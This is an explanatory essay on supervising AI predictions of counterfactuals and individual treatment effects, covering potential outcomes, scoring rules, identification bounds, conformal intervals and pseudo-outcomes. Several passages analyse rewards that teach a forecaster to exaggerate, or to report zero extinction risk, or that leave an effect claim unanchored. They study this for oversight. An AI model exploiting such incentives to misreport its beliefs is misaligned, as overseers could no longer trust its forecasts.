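# Overseeing AI predictions whose ground truth can never be observed

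## Predictions that no later observation can settle

People who train or supervise an AI system need to tell its good predictions from its bad ones, and they usually do this by waiting for the outcome. If a model forecasts rain for Tuesday, they can check on Tuesday whether it rained. Machine-learning researchers use the term "ground truth" for the fact that shows whether a prediction was right. For some predictions, nobody will ever see the ground truth, and for others it will become available only decades after the decision that depended on the prediction. People still want such predictions because many medical and political decisions depend on them, and AI systems will supply them on request.

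An AI system might tell a doctor that a drug will add three years to a particular patient's life. It might tell a state legislature that a health-insurance bill legislators rejected would have prevented several thousand deaths. It might also put the probability of human extinction before 2100 at 1%.

Human experts already make claims that no later observation can settle. The economists Bruce Meyer and Angela Wyse estimate that expanding Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, in some states saved about 27,400 lives from 2010 to 2022, UChicago News reports. They also estimate that the expansion could have prevented another 12,800 deaths had every state taken part. On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,800 people have answered the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, and the crowd's forecast was 1% as of October 2025. Laudy's *The Digital Twin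 Counterfactual Framework* (2026) proposes a simulator, possibly a large language model, that would play out an individual patient's future with and without a treatment.

Nobody can check a prediction of how much a drug will help a particular patient, because it compares her outcome with the drug to her outcome without it, and only one of these will happen. If she takes the drug, longer follow-up and better instruments can't show what would have happened without it. A trial can at least measure the drug's average effect across many patients.

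The rejected law has the same problem, and it also can't be tested by experiment, because we can't randomly assign similar countries to pass or reject it. Meyer and Wyse could partly get around this by comparing US states. Using records on 37.5 million adults, they found that Medicaid expansion lowered mortality by 2.5% relative to the change in states that didn't expand, according to NBER's *Medicaid’s Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults*. Estimating how many deaths the remaining states could have prevented means assuming that expansion would have worked there much as it did elsewhere, which no later death records can confirm. A single national decision, such as entering a war, doesn't allow even this kind of comparison. Claims about what would have happened, or would happen, under a policy other than the one adopted are called policy counterfactuals. In *Improving Judgments of Existential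 Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose forecasting tournaments to compare policies for preventing catastrophe, but concede that such claims "can never be objectively resolved".

By contrast, a prediction about whether an event will happen by 2100 can eventually be checked, and the only problem is the delay. A developer training a model this year cannot use a score that arrives in three-quarters of a century, and a government deciding how to respond to the risk cannot wait for it either.

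Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if extinction does not happen, because if it does, nobody will be left to record the outcome or credit those who predicted it.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians have a notation for the patient's case that also applies to the law. The potential outcomes are Y(1), the outcome a person would have with the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome the same person would have without it. If the patient would live seven years with the drug and four without it, then Y(1) = 7, Y(0) = 4, and the drug's effect on her is the difference, three years.

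Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this obstacle the "fundamental problem of causal inference": nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland stressed the word "observe". In his example, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can see her test score at the end, but we will never see the score she would have had on the standard programme. He also discussed flicking a light switch on and off and watching the lamp, which lets us infer both outcomes only if we assume that the room is the same from one moment to the next. That is a very good assumption for a lamp, unless the light had been flickering on its own beforehand.

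Holland called this way round the problem the scientific solution. The other, the statistical solution, gives up on the individual and goes for an average. It works because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Nobody can observe the quantity inside the brackets on the left for any one person. The two terms on the right are easier to obtain, because one group of people can supply the first and another group the second, provided the groups are comparable. Randomised trials are designed to make them comparable. Holland concluded that both solutions rely on untestable assumptions.

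Three quantities follow from the notation, and much confusion in this subject comes from sliding between them.

- The individual treatment effect (ITE) is Y(1) − Y(0) for one particular person or unit.
- The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average of that difference among people who share the same recorded characteristics, such as age, sex and test results.
- The average treatment effect is the average over a whole population.

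Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, describe patients with a given set of characteristics, of whom 49% recover if treated and 21% recover if not. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is 28 percentage points. The individual treatment effect (ITE) is +1 for a patient who recovers only with the drug, 0 for one whose outcome is the same either way, and −1 for one who recovers only without it, so no patient has an ITE of 0.28. An AI system that reports "this drug raises your chance of recovery by 28 points" has given a CATE, which a trial can check. But "this drug will cure you, and you would have stayed ill without it" is a claim about the patient's ITE, which records of other patients, however many, do not in general settle.

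### Is there one fixed effect per person?

The notation treats Y(1) and Y(0) as two numbers attached to the patient in advance, but we observe only one. Some statisticians deny that such a pair exists. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) objected that conclusions may depend on modelling assumptions that nobody can check, because they concern outcomes that by definition nobody observes. He and Senn later argued that fixed potential outcomes make sense only in a fully determined universe, and that even there our ignorance would leave us with probabilities. They advise treating the patient when the CATE is positive and ignoring the ITE. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends the opposite view with a proof that a decision-maker can care about what would have happened and still choose coherently, and adds that statisticians should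 not dictate anyone's preferences. That seems right as far as it goes, but having coherent preferences about what would have happened does not show that there is a definite fact about it.

De Paula and Tamer (2026), in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, take a middle position by giving each person a probability distribution of outcomes under each treatment instead of a fixed number. The effect on the individual is then the difference between two means, and the usual trial comparison still estimates the population average. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, imagine one school trying out a new curriculum repeatedly. Its individual treatment effect (ITE) changes with every run because the pupils differ and chance plays a part. The average of those ITEs can have the opposite sign from the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) for schools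 with the same recorded characteristics. In models they fitted to data on New York City high schools, the two measures had opposite signs for a high percentage of the schools, even when pure chance in the outcomes was removed.

Battey and Edgar (2026), in *Treatment Effect*, would go further and drop average differences as the standard target too. In their view, a treatment acts on the probability distribution of the outcome, and a good measure of its effect should stay the same from one sample to the next. Suppose a drug triples everyone's odds of recovery. One patient's chance of recovery rises from 50% to 75%, a gain of 25 points, while another's rises from 5% to only about 14%, a gain of about 9. The average gain in points therefore depends on who enrols, even though the drug multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount.

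For overseers, the dispute matters mostly for what an AI system's claim means. If outcomes are partly random, even a perfect model could not have predicted this patient's realised difference, and it is more sensible to ask about her mean effect. Treating outcomes as partly random seems right for most drugs and nearly all policies. But it does not supply the missing observation, because a doctor who treats her sees one draw from her distribution of outcomes with treatment and none from her distribution without it.

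### Scores that reward an honest probability

When an outcome is observed, proper scoring rules are a well-understood way to grade the predicted probability. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it actually believes, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

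Suppose that a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. By its own lights, the penalty it should expect for stating p is

0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

The last term is fixed, so the forecaster can lower the expected score only by shrinking the squared term, which is zero at p = 0.7. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21. Stating 90% to look decisive raises it to 0.25, as does hedging at 50%, and stating 100% raises it to 0.30. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, gives the general result that when the true probability is q, the expected score is lowest at p = q, where it equals q(1 − q).

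A score can look reasonable without rewarding honest reports. If the penalty is the plain distance between p and x instead of the squared gap, our forecaster's expected penalty is 0.7 − 0.4p. This keeps falling as p rises, so a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 100%, and learns to exaggerate when rewarded this way.

Every one of these formulas contains x. Without an outcome there is nothing to subtract from p.

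### From a score to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training makes attempts like the better-scoring ones more likely. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B this way on 7,076 questions about news events. The model made eight attempts at each question, each consisting of reasoning that ended in a probability. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of their group of eight. If the event happened, training favoured an attempt that ended at 80% over one that ended at 60%. Any single question may move the model in the wrong direction, since unlikely events do happen, but over thousands of questions the adjustments should average out towards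 the real frequencies. On 965 held-out questions, the average Brier score fell from 0.186 to 0.165.

Nobody graded the reasoning in that experiment, so the outcome alone determined which habits of thought training reinforced. The questions resolved within 7 to 90 days, using events that had already happened by the time of training. The same procedure would also run on a score computed from something other than the outcome, and it would just as strongly reinforce whatever reasoning raised that score.

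Turtel and colleagues also compared five strictly proper scoring rules, which all have the same best report in theory. The resulting models differed noticeably in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, with an average mismatch ranging from about 4 to nearly 10 percentage points. Such differences can arise because a finite amount of training can stop short of the best report. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run per rule, so the ranking may change with more runs.

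When no usable score exists, developers rely on human judgment, which has its own limits. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that the supervisor cannot judge unaided, for instance by giving the supervisor a second AI system that looks for errors in the first one's work. Often the supervisor lacks only time or skill, as when a program has a bug that a better programmer would find. But no amount of skill is enough to check a predicted individual treatment effect (ITE), because one of the outcomes needed to check it never occurs.

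### Anchored rewards

A reward is anchored for a quantity if its expected value is highest when the model reports its honest best estimate of that quantity, and unanchored otherwise. This definition concerns the model's honesty, not how much it knows. *AlphaBet* (2026), which also trains language models to forecast, distinguishes a "reporting gap", between what a model states and what the evidence it has gathered supports, from an "information gap", between that evidence and everything available at the time. Under an anchored reward, a model can't raise its expected reward through a reporting gap. But a model that has read too little can still earn the highest expected reward available to it and be badly wrong.

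We can test any check by asking which report earns the best expected score. The Brier score on a question that resolves in sixty days passes, because the best report is the probability the model actually believes. When the same score is applied to recoveries among patients who took a drug, the best report in Dawid and Senn's example is 49%, the chance of recovery with treatment. The reward is anchored for that number but not for the drug's effect, because the score doesn't depend on the 21% who would recover without treatment. The model could therefore claim any effect without changing its score. If the reward is instead a doctor's rating of how convincing the explanation sounds, the best report is whichever one that doctor finds most convincing.

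Even a proper scoring rule, which normally rewards a model for reporting its real probability, can fail to do so when the question is about extinction. Let q be the model's real probability of extinction by 2100, let p be the probability it reports, and suppose the Brier penalty is applied on the day the question resolves. If extinction happens, which has probability q, nobody is left to apply the penalty. If it doesn't, the penalty is p². The expected penalty is therefore (1 − q)p², which for any q below 1 is lowest when the model reports zero. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, in which the median domain expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record on short-range questions, gave 1%. Even if the experts' 6% were exactly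 right, the 1% forecast would score better in every future where someone is left to score it, with a penalty of 0.0001 against 0.0036, and a forecast of zero would score better still.

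## What data can show about one person's treatment effect

A randomised trial could be so large that chance no longer affects the result, with every patient taking the assigned treatment and nobody dropping out. If 60% recovered with the drug and 40% without it, the average effect would be a gain of 20 percentage points. But the results would not show how many patients the drug helps, how many it harms, or whether a particular patient is in either group.

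### Two populations with identical trial results

When the only outcomes are recovery and no recovery, there are four types of patient. Some recover either way, some never recover, some recover only with the drug (an individual treatment effect, or ITE, of +1), and some recover only without it (an ITE of −1).

Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, describe everything the trial leaves open with a single unknown number t, the share of patients who recover either way. The 60% who recover with the drug consist of these patients and the ones it helps. The 40% who recover without it consist of the same patients and the ones it would harm. Therefore

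share the drug helps = 0.6 − t

share the drug harms = 0.4 − t

The remaining patients, who never recover, also make up a share t. No share can be negative, so t lies between 0 and 0.4. The drug could therefore help from 20% to 60% of patients and harm from 0% to 40%. Subtracting the share harmed from the share helped cancels t, so the difference is always 20 percentage points.

The two extremes look like this:

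| | Population A (t = 0.4) | Population B (t = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 40% | 0% |
| Recover only with the drug | 20% | 60% |
| Recover only without the drug | 0% | 40% |
| Never recover | 40% | 0% |
| **Trial result with the drug** | 60% recover | 60% recover |
| **Trial result without the drug** | 40% recover | 40% recover |

In population A, the drug helps 20% of patients and makes no difference to the rest. In population B, it helps 60% and harms the other 40%. A larger trial couldn't distinguish the two populations, because it would only confirm the same two recovery rates. Knowing a patient's outcome doesn't settle whether the drug helped them either. Among patients who took the drug and recovered, the drug made the difference for one in three in population A and for all of them in population B.

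Zhang and Richardson also ask how narrow a range for the ITE can be if it must include the true effect for at least 95% of patients, whichever population is the real one. Whenever both recovery rates lie between 5% and 95%, the only such range is −1 to 1, which excludes nothing. A narrower range is possible when the outcome is rare. If 2% of patients recover with a drug and 1% without it, the drug can change the outcome for at most 3% of them, so "no effect" is correct for at least 97%, even though the drug doubles the recovery rate.

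### From identical data to an unanchored reward

A quantity is identified if the distribution of observable data, together with stated assumptions, determines its value. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) restates this as the condition that any two possible populations that differ in the effect must also differ in the data they produce. The average effect meets this condition in a randomised trial, but the share of patients the drug harms does not, because populations A and B differ in that share and produce the same data.

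Because of this failure, no reward based on the trial data can favour the true answer in both populations. Suppose a developer trains a model to report the share of patients the drug harms, using any reward formula that depends only on the report and the trial data. Population A produces each possible dataset with the same probability as population B does, so a given report earns the same reward in both, averaged over the data the trial might produce. The report that earns the most on average in A therefore also earns the most in B, but the true answer is 0% in A and 40% in B.

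A model that is unsure which population is real faces the same problem. If it gives population A a probability of w, its honest best estimate of the share harmed is 40% × (1 − w). The reward it should expect for reporting r is

w × E_A[R(r)] + (1 − w) × E_B[R(r)] = E[R(r)]

because the two expectations on the left are equal. The model's belief w has dropped out. A model that is 90% confident in population A should honestly report 4%, and one that is 10% confident should report 36%, yet the same report earns both of them the most. The reward is unanchored for the share harmed. A reward that pays the same for every report avoids the contradiction, but a model can't learn anything from it.

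The argument also applies to claims about individual patients, as long as the model bases them on characteristics that the scorer also records. It would fail if a model could identify in advance the patients whom the drug helps. The scorer could then treat the model's label as another recorded characteristic and find that every labelled patient given the drug recovered and none of those not given it did, which would establish the ITE for everyone with the label. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that trial data determine the share of people harmed only in such extreme cases, where, among people with the same recorded characteristics, at least one of the two treatments always leads to the same outcome, and few real treatments are that predictable.

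### Simulating the missing outcome

Laudy's digital-twin framework is designed to generate the missing outcome. The simulator takes a patient's recorded characteristics, a treatment, and a random draw that represents everything unrecorded about her. It runs once with the drug and once without it, using the same random draw, and the difference between the two results is her simulated individual treatment effect (ITE).

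Laudy proposes a sequence of tests for such a simulator. Researchers first compare simulated with real outcomes separately for treated and untreated patients, then within groups of similar patients, and then patient by patient. After that, they compare the simulated average effect with the result of a real trial. Passing these tests justifies some trust in the simulator's estimates of average effects, including the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) for each group. But researchers never see both outcomes for the same person, so none of these tests can show whether the patients who would do well with the drug are also the ones who would do well without it. Statisticians describe this dependence with a function called a copula.

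The choice of copula can greatly change the estimated share of people who benefit. In Laudy's example, outcomes average 6 with treatment and 5 without it, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. One simulator assumes a correlation of 0.9 between a person's two outcomes and predicts that 87% of people benefit. Another assumes a correlation of −0.5 and predicts that 61% benefit and 39% are harmed. Both match the outcomes in each arm of the trial exactly, so both pass every comparison with real data. A developer who rewarded simulators for matching those outcomes would give the two the same score.

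Laudy puts the possible share of people who benefit at 60% to 100%, but the lower figure is too high because it assumes that the worst case is a perfect negative correlation. Kallus's general bound gives a minimum of about 20% for the same numbers, which occurs when most people lose a little from treatment and a minority gain a lot.

If a developer asks a large language model for the two outcomes in separate runs, the random parts are independent, which amounts to choosing a copula by accident. The developer could instead ask for both outcomes in one prompt or fix the random seed, but Laudy states that both methods only impose a dependence and provide no evidence that it is the right one.

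The framework also requires the simulator's accuracy to carry over from the treatment a patient received to the one she didn't. Laudy writes this as a bound. If the simulator's error on the observed arm is at most ε, its error on the other arm is at most ε + δ, where δ is a penalty for extrapolating. The penalty should be small for two doses of the same drug, if the simulator handles both in the same way. It may be large if the treatment is unlike anything in the simulator's training data, or if the two treatments work through different mechanisms, as a drug and a behavioural programme do. The riskiest case is a simulator that researchers have checked on only one arm, because it could predict every observed outcome perfectly and still be badly wrong about the counterfactuals.

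Researchers can detect some of these failures. They can compare the simulator's errors in the two arms, check its average effect against a randomised trial, or have it simulate two identical placebos and see whether the predicted outcomes differ. If a trial has enough patients in both arms, researchers can check each outcome distribution directly, which removes most of the worry about extrapolation. Even then, the copula remains unknown. According to Laudy, no simulator based on a language model has yet passed the full set of tests for any specific causal question.

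More accurate prediction does help narrow down the ITE. Among patients with the same characteristics, the standard deviation of the ITE cannot exceed the sum of the standard deviations of the two outcomes. This limit is 4 points in Laudy's example. If better measurements let a simulator predict each outcome to within a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the limit would fall to 0.4 points, however the two outcomes depend on each other.

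### Bounds on how many people a treatment harms

Recorded characteristics can narrow the range even when they predict outcomes only moderately well. Suppose half the patients in the 60/40 trial carry a genetic marker. Among carriers, 90% recover with the drug and 20% without it. Among the rest, 30% recover with the drug and 60% without it. The overall rates are still 60% and 40%.

The drug lowers recovery among non-carriers by 30 points, so it must harm at least 30% of them, or 15% of all patients. There is also a new upper limit, because anyone the drug harms would have recovered without it and fails to recover with it. In each group, the share harmed therefore can't exceed the share who recover without the drug or the share who fail to recover with it. Among carriers, those shares are 20% and 10%, so the drug harms at most 10%. Among non-carriers, they are 60% and 70%, so it harms at most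 60%. Averaging over the two groups gives an upper limit of 35%. The drug therefore harms between 15% and 35% of all patients, which rules out both population A and population B.

Kallus proves that this calculation gives the tightest possible bounds. With X for the recorded characteristics:

lowest share harmed = E[max(−CATE(X), 0)]

highest share harmed = E[min(recovery rate without the drug given X, non-recovery rate with the drug given X)]

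The bounds require that, among people with the same characteristics, everyone has some chance of receiving either treatment, and the treatment they receive is unrelated to their potential outcomes. Randomisation ensures both. In an observational study, researchers must assume they have recorded every characteristic that affects both treatment and outcome.

Kallus applied the bounds to an experiment with unemployed people in France, where the outcome was finding work within six months. Moving everyone from privately run to publicly run job counselling would slightly raise the average re-employment rate. Without participants' characteristics, the data were compatible with the change harming nobody. When the analysis included those characteristics, the lower bound on the share of people harmed rose above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so the change would leave some people unemployed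 who would otherwise have found work. An analyst can't identify these people, only groups whose average effect is negative, and some members of those groups may still benefit.

A researcher could also close the gap by assuming that the drug harms nobody. In the 60/40 trial, t would then be 0.4 and the drug would help exactly 20% of patients. The overall results could not contradict this assumption, but the results by genetic marker would.

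### Prediction intervals for one person

When the outcome is a quantity such as years of survival, an overseer might ask for a range that contains the patient's ITE. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, build such ranges with conformal prediction, which uses data the model was not trained on to correct the ranges of any prediction model, even an inaccurate one.

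Researchers split the treated patients into two sets. They use the first set to fit a model that predicts a low and a high value for each patient's outcome. They use the second to measure how far each real outcome falls outside or inside its predicted range. They then find the margin needed to cover the required percentage of outcomes in the second set, and adjust every range by it. A poor model leads to a large margin, so its ranges become wide but still contain the outcome often enough. The researchers do the same for untreated patients. If some kinds of patient were more likely to receive the treatment, the researchers give more weight to the underrepresented kinds.

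For a new patient, the outcomes with and without the drug are both unknown. The simplest method is to build a 97.5% range for each and subtract. If the ranges are 4 to 10 years with the drug and 2 to 7 years without it, the interval for the effect runs from 4 − 7 = −3 years to 10 − 2 = 8 years. Each range misses at most 2.5% of the time, so the interval contains the true effect at least 95% of the time, however the two outcomes depend on each other, but it is wide.

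The guarantee is

P(Y(1) − Y(0) lies in the interval for X) ≥ 95%

If researchers repeated the whole process many times, each time randomly selecting new study patients and one new person from the same population, the new person's ITE would fall inside her interval at least 95% of the time. This holds for any sample size and any distribution of outcomes, if the researchers randomised treatment with known probabilities and everyone took their assigned treatment.

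The 95% is an average across patients, so the chance that a particular patient's ITE lies in her interval, given her age and test results, may be different. Coverage could be 99% for four-fifths of patients and only 79% for the rest, and still average 95%. Lei and Candès acknowledge this limit, and note that no method can guarantee coverage at every set of characteristics without either modelling assumptions or uselessly wide intervals. *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026) gets closer by guaranteeing coverage for people similar to the patient. Coverage at her exact characteristics can still fall short, but by less as the comparison group becomes more like her. If there are too few comparable patients, the interval becomes infinite, so the doctor can at least see that the data put no limits on her ITE.

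Shorter intervals are possible, but they may cover the true effect less often than intended. For people who were in the study, one outcome is known, so only the other needs a range. Lei and Candès trained a second model to predict these shorter intervals for new patients, and it reached the target coverage in their simulations. But that coverage isn't guaranteed unless researchers add another round of calibration, which widens the intervals again. *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (Tao, Zhou and Yang, 2026) gives a simple case in which the method's 90% intervals cover the true effect for only 75.5% of new patients, however large the study. This happens because the intervals allow for uncertainty about only one outcome, and both of a new patient's outcomes are unknown.

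Without randomisation, the guarantee is weaker. Researchers must assume that they have recorded everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and even then coverage is only approximate and depends on a good estimate of either the outcome ranges or each person's chance of being treated. Tao and colleagues prove that a method that reached its stated coverage in every such study would have to produce intervals of infinite average length, so some extra assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They obtain finite intervals by assuming, among other things, that a person's two outcomes are independent once her characteristics are known. *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects* (2025) also narrows the intervals by assuming how the two outcomes are related. A trial that gives each person only one treatment cannot test assumptions about that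 relationship.

If a conformal interval for a drug's effect on a patient's lifespan stops at eight added years, an overseer can use it to reject an AI system's claim that the drug will add twenty. This check may not help often. Lei and Candès tried the version of their method that gives shorter intervals on data modelled on the National Study of Learning Mindsets, a large trial of a behavioural intervention. They found intervals entirely above zero only when they accepted an error rate of more than 25%.

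### Giving one person both treatments

In a crossover trial, each person receives both treatments at different times. Suppose the 60/40 drug treats migraine, and researchers give every patient the drug for one attack and a placebo for another. If patients never change type, 80% of patients in population A will have the same result both times, compared with none in population B, so switching each patient once is enough to tell the populations apart.

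Real attacks vary, though. If every patient had a 60% chance of recovery with the drug and a 40% chance without it, independently for each attack, 48% would have the same result with the drug as without it. The researchers would see the same 48% if each patient always responded the same way to each treatment, and the drug helped 36% of patients and harmed 16%. To separate lasting differences between patients from luck, they need to observe several attacks per patient under each treatment.

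An N-of-1 trial compares treatments in a single patient, who might alternate weekly between drug and placebo for a month or more, ideally without knowing which she is taking. *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a trial estimates the patient's average effect, given everything about her that was already fixed when the trial began. This is a conditional average treatment effect (CATE), but it conditions on so much that she is probably the only person it describes. The effect on any given day remains unknown, because only one of her two outcomes can be observed that day.

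The estimate is her mean outcome on treatment minus her mean outcome off it. If her daily pain score has a standard deviation of 2 points, and she takes the drug on 14 of 28 days, the standard error is about 0.76 points. Running the trial for 112 days halves the standard error.

This calculation assumes that the treatment given on one day does not affect outcomes on later days, and that her condition is stable, so that a day on the drug in week one is comparable to one in week seven. Piccininni and colleagues suggest checking whether her outcomes under the same treatment drift over time, but warn that a short trial can easily miss a drift. Researchers can reduce carryover from the previous treatment by discarding the first measurements after each switch, as *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (2024) describes. They can also combine trials from many patients,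 which improves each patient's estimate if the effects follow a common distribution.

Under these assumptions, an N-of-1 trial can supply an anchored reward. Before the trial, a model predicts the patient's average effect, r. The penalty is the squared difference between r and the measured effect. If the patient's true average effect is τ, the expected penalty is (r − τ)² plus the variance of the measurement, so the expected penalty is lowest when r = τ. When the assumptions fail, the reward is anchored to the wrong number. For example, if a painkiller still works during the placebo weeks, the measured effect is too small, and training teaches the model to understate the drug's effect.

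N-of-1 trials suit chronic, stable conditions such as persistent pain or poor sleep, and treatments that start and stop working quickly. Piccininni and colleagues give vaccines as an example of where the design fails. If the first vaccine gives a patient lifelong immunity, we can never observe how she would have fared with the second. The design also fails for a drug that might add three years to a patient's life, because we can observe how long she lives with the drug or without it, but not both.

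## Scoring effect predictions with a substitute for the missing outcome

Statisticians can't observe Y(1) − Y(0), so they score effect predictions against a pseudo-outcome. They compute this number from observed data, and its average equals the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) under stated assumptions. The pseudo-outcome can be far from the true effect for a single patient, but the errors cancel over enough patients.

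### A pseudo-outcome for a randomised trial

Suppose a coin toss decides who gets the drug, and Y is 1 for a patient who recovers and 0 for one who doesn't. Let Z be 2Y for treated patients and −2Y for untreated patients. Nobody's individual treatment effect (ITE) can be 2 or −2 here, so Z is plainly no estimate of one person's effect. But among patients with the same recorded characteristics X, half get the drug and half don't, so

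E[Z | X] = ½ × 2E[Y(1) | X] − ½ × 2E[Y(0) | X] = CATE(X)

The doubling makes up for the half of the group whose outcome with that treatment is missing.

Now suppose a model predicts an effect of r for these patients. Write Z − r as (Z − CATE) + (CATE − r) and square it. The cross term averages zero, because Z − CATE does, which leaves

E[(Z − r)² | X] = (r − CATE(X))² + Var(Z | X)

The prediction does not affect the variance, so the expected penalty is lowest when r = CATE(X). Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, describe the same method for a trial that treats any known share p of patients. They divide Y by p for treated patients and by −(1 − p) for the rest. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) uses this method to score a language model prompted to predict treatment effects directly for a trial that gave people Medicaid.

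The price is noise. In the trial where 60% recover with the drug and 40% without it, Z is 2 for 30% of patients, −2 for 20% and 0 for the other half. It averages 0.2, and its variance is 2 − 0.2² = 1.96. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether predicting 0.2 for everyone beats predicting 0. For each patient, the difference between the two penalties is

Z² − (Z − 0.2)² = 0.4Z − 0.04

This averages 0.04 in favour of the correct prediction, with a standard deviation of 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56. The average reaches 1.96 standard errors when 0.04 = 1.96 × 0.56/√n, which takes about 750 patients. A trial of that size would still miss the threshold half the time, and reaching it 80% of the time takes about 1,540 patients. Closer predictions take more patients to tell apart. For 0.2 and 0.1, the average reaches 1.96 standard errors at about 3,000 patients.

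Comparing two predictions' scores works better than reading either score alone, because even a perfect prediction in this trial has an expected penalty of 1.96. The Z² term cancels in the comparison. *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends such comparisons partly because they are less sensitive to errors in the quantities the scorer has to estimate.

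Scoring finished predictions is also much easier than learning the CATE from scratch. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017) cites a worst-case result for estimating a function of d characteristics that has p bounded derivatives. With N people, the error can't shrink faster than N^(−p/(2p+d)). For two derivatives and 20 characteristics, halving the error could take about 4,000 times as much data. Comparing two predictions requires estimating only one average, however many characteristics the model used.

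### Data without a coin toss

Outside trials, doctors and patients choose treatments, and the people who get a drug may differ from those who don't. The propensity score, e(X), is the probability that someone with characteristics X gets the treatment. In *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Nie and Wager (2017) show how much adjusting for it can matter, using data on phone calls urging people to vote. Some kinds of people were more likely than others to get a call. In a naive comparison, a call appears to raise turnout by 4 percentage points. After adjusting for the different probabilities, the estimated effect is less than 1 point in either direction.

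The simplest substitute divides the outcome Y by e(X), the probability of treatment, for treated people and by −(1 − e(X)) for untreated people. If severely ill patients get the drug 80% of the time, a recovery counts as 1.25 for a treated patient and −5 for an untreated one. The few untreated patients get large weights because they represent everyone whose untreated outcome is missing. This makes the average correct, but a handful of people can dominate it.

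A doubly robust pseudo-outcome reduces this noise by starting from predicted outcomes. With T = 1 for treated people and 0 for untreated people, the formula in Kennedy (2020), *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, is

φ = μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) + (T − ê(X)) / [ê(X)(1 − ê(X))] × (Y − μ̂_T(X))

Here μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ are a statistical model's predictions of the outcome with and without treatment, and ê is the estimated propensity. The last term corrects the predicted effect using the difference between the person's real and predicted outcomes. In the 60/40 trial with accurate outcome predictions, φ is +1 for treated patients who recover and untreated patients who don't, and −1 for everyone else. It still averages 0.2, but its variance is 0.96, so the same comparison needs about 370 patients instead of 750.

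"Doubly robust" means that the average is correct if either the outcome predictions or the propensities are. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) sets out the proof in two cases. If the outcome predictions are right, the correction averages zero. If the propensities are right, the correction averages exactly the error in the outcome predictions and cancels it. When both are wrong, the errors multiply. Suppose the outcome model puts treated patients' recovery 5 points too low, and the estimated propensity is 0.5 when the true one is 0.6. The pseudo-outcome is then off by (0.6/0.5 − 1) × 5 = 1 point on average. Researchers use cross-fitting, which means fitting both models on different people from the ones they score, so that the models can't memorise the outcomes they are supposed to predict.

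Nie and Wager's R-learner uses a different loss, with m̂(X) for the predicted outcome of people like this whichever treatment they get:

R-loss = [(Y − m̂(X)) − (T − ê(X)) × r]²

In the 60/40 trial, m is 0.5. The recovery rate is 0.1 above m for treated patients, whose T − e is +0.5, and 0.1 below m for untreated patients, whose T − e is −0.5. The loss is lowest when 0.5 × r equals 0.1, which gives r = 0.2 again.

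We can also write the R-loss as a squared error against the pseudo-outcome (Y − m̂)/(T − ê), with weight (T − ê)². *Robust estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized trials leveraging external data* (2025) notes that the R-learner and the doubly robust method coincide when everyone has the same chance of treatment. Otherwise, the R-loss gives little weight to groups in which nearly everybody, or nearly nobody, gets the drug. The average weight is about 0.01 in a group where 99% get it, compared with 0.25 where half do. This limits the influence of huge pseudo-outcomes, but it also means that badly wrong predictions for such a group barely raise the loss.

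None of these formulas protects against unmeasured confounding, an unrecorded difference between treated and untreated people that affects the outcome. Suppose a drug does nothing, but doctors tend to give it to patients who look fit. Among patients with identical records, 70% of the treated are fit and 40% of the untreated, and fitness raises the chance of recovery by 30 points. The treated then recover more often by 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 points. This calculation uses the simple bias formula in *Sensitivity Analysis of Causal Treatment Effect Estimation for Clustered Observational Data* (2023), which multiplies the hidden factor's effect by its imbalance between the groups. Every score in this section would rate a prediction of +9 points above the correct prediction of zero, and more data would only make that wrong ranking more certain. Kennedy notes that his results hold whether or not the causal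 assumptions do, because they concern the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated people with the same characteristics, which equals the CATE only under those assumptions.

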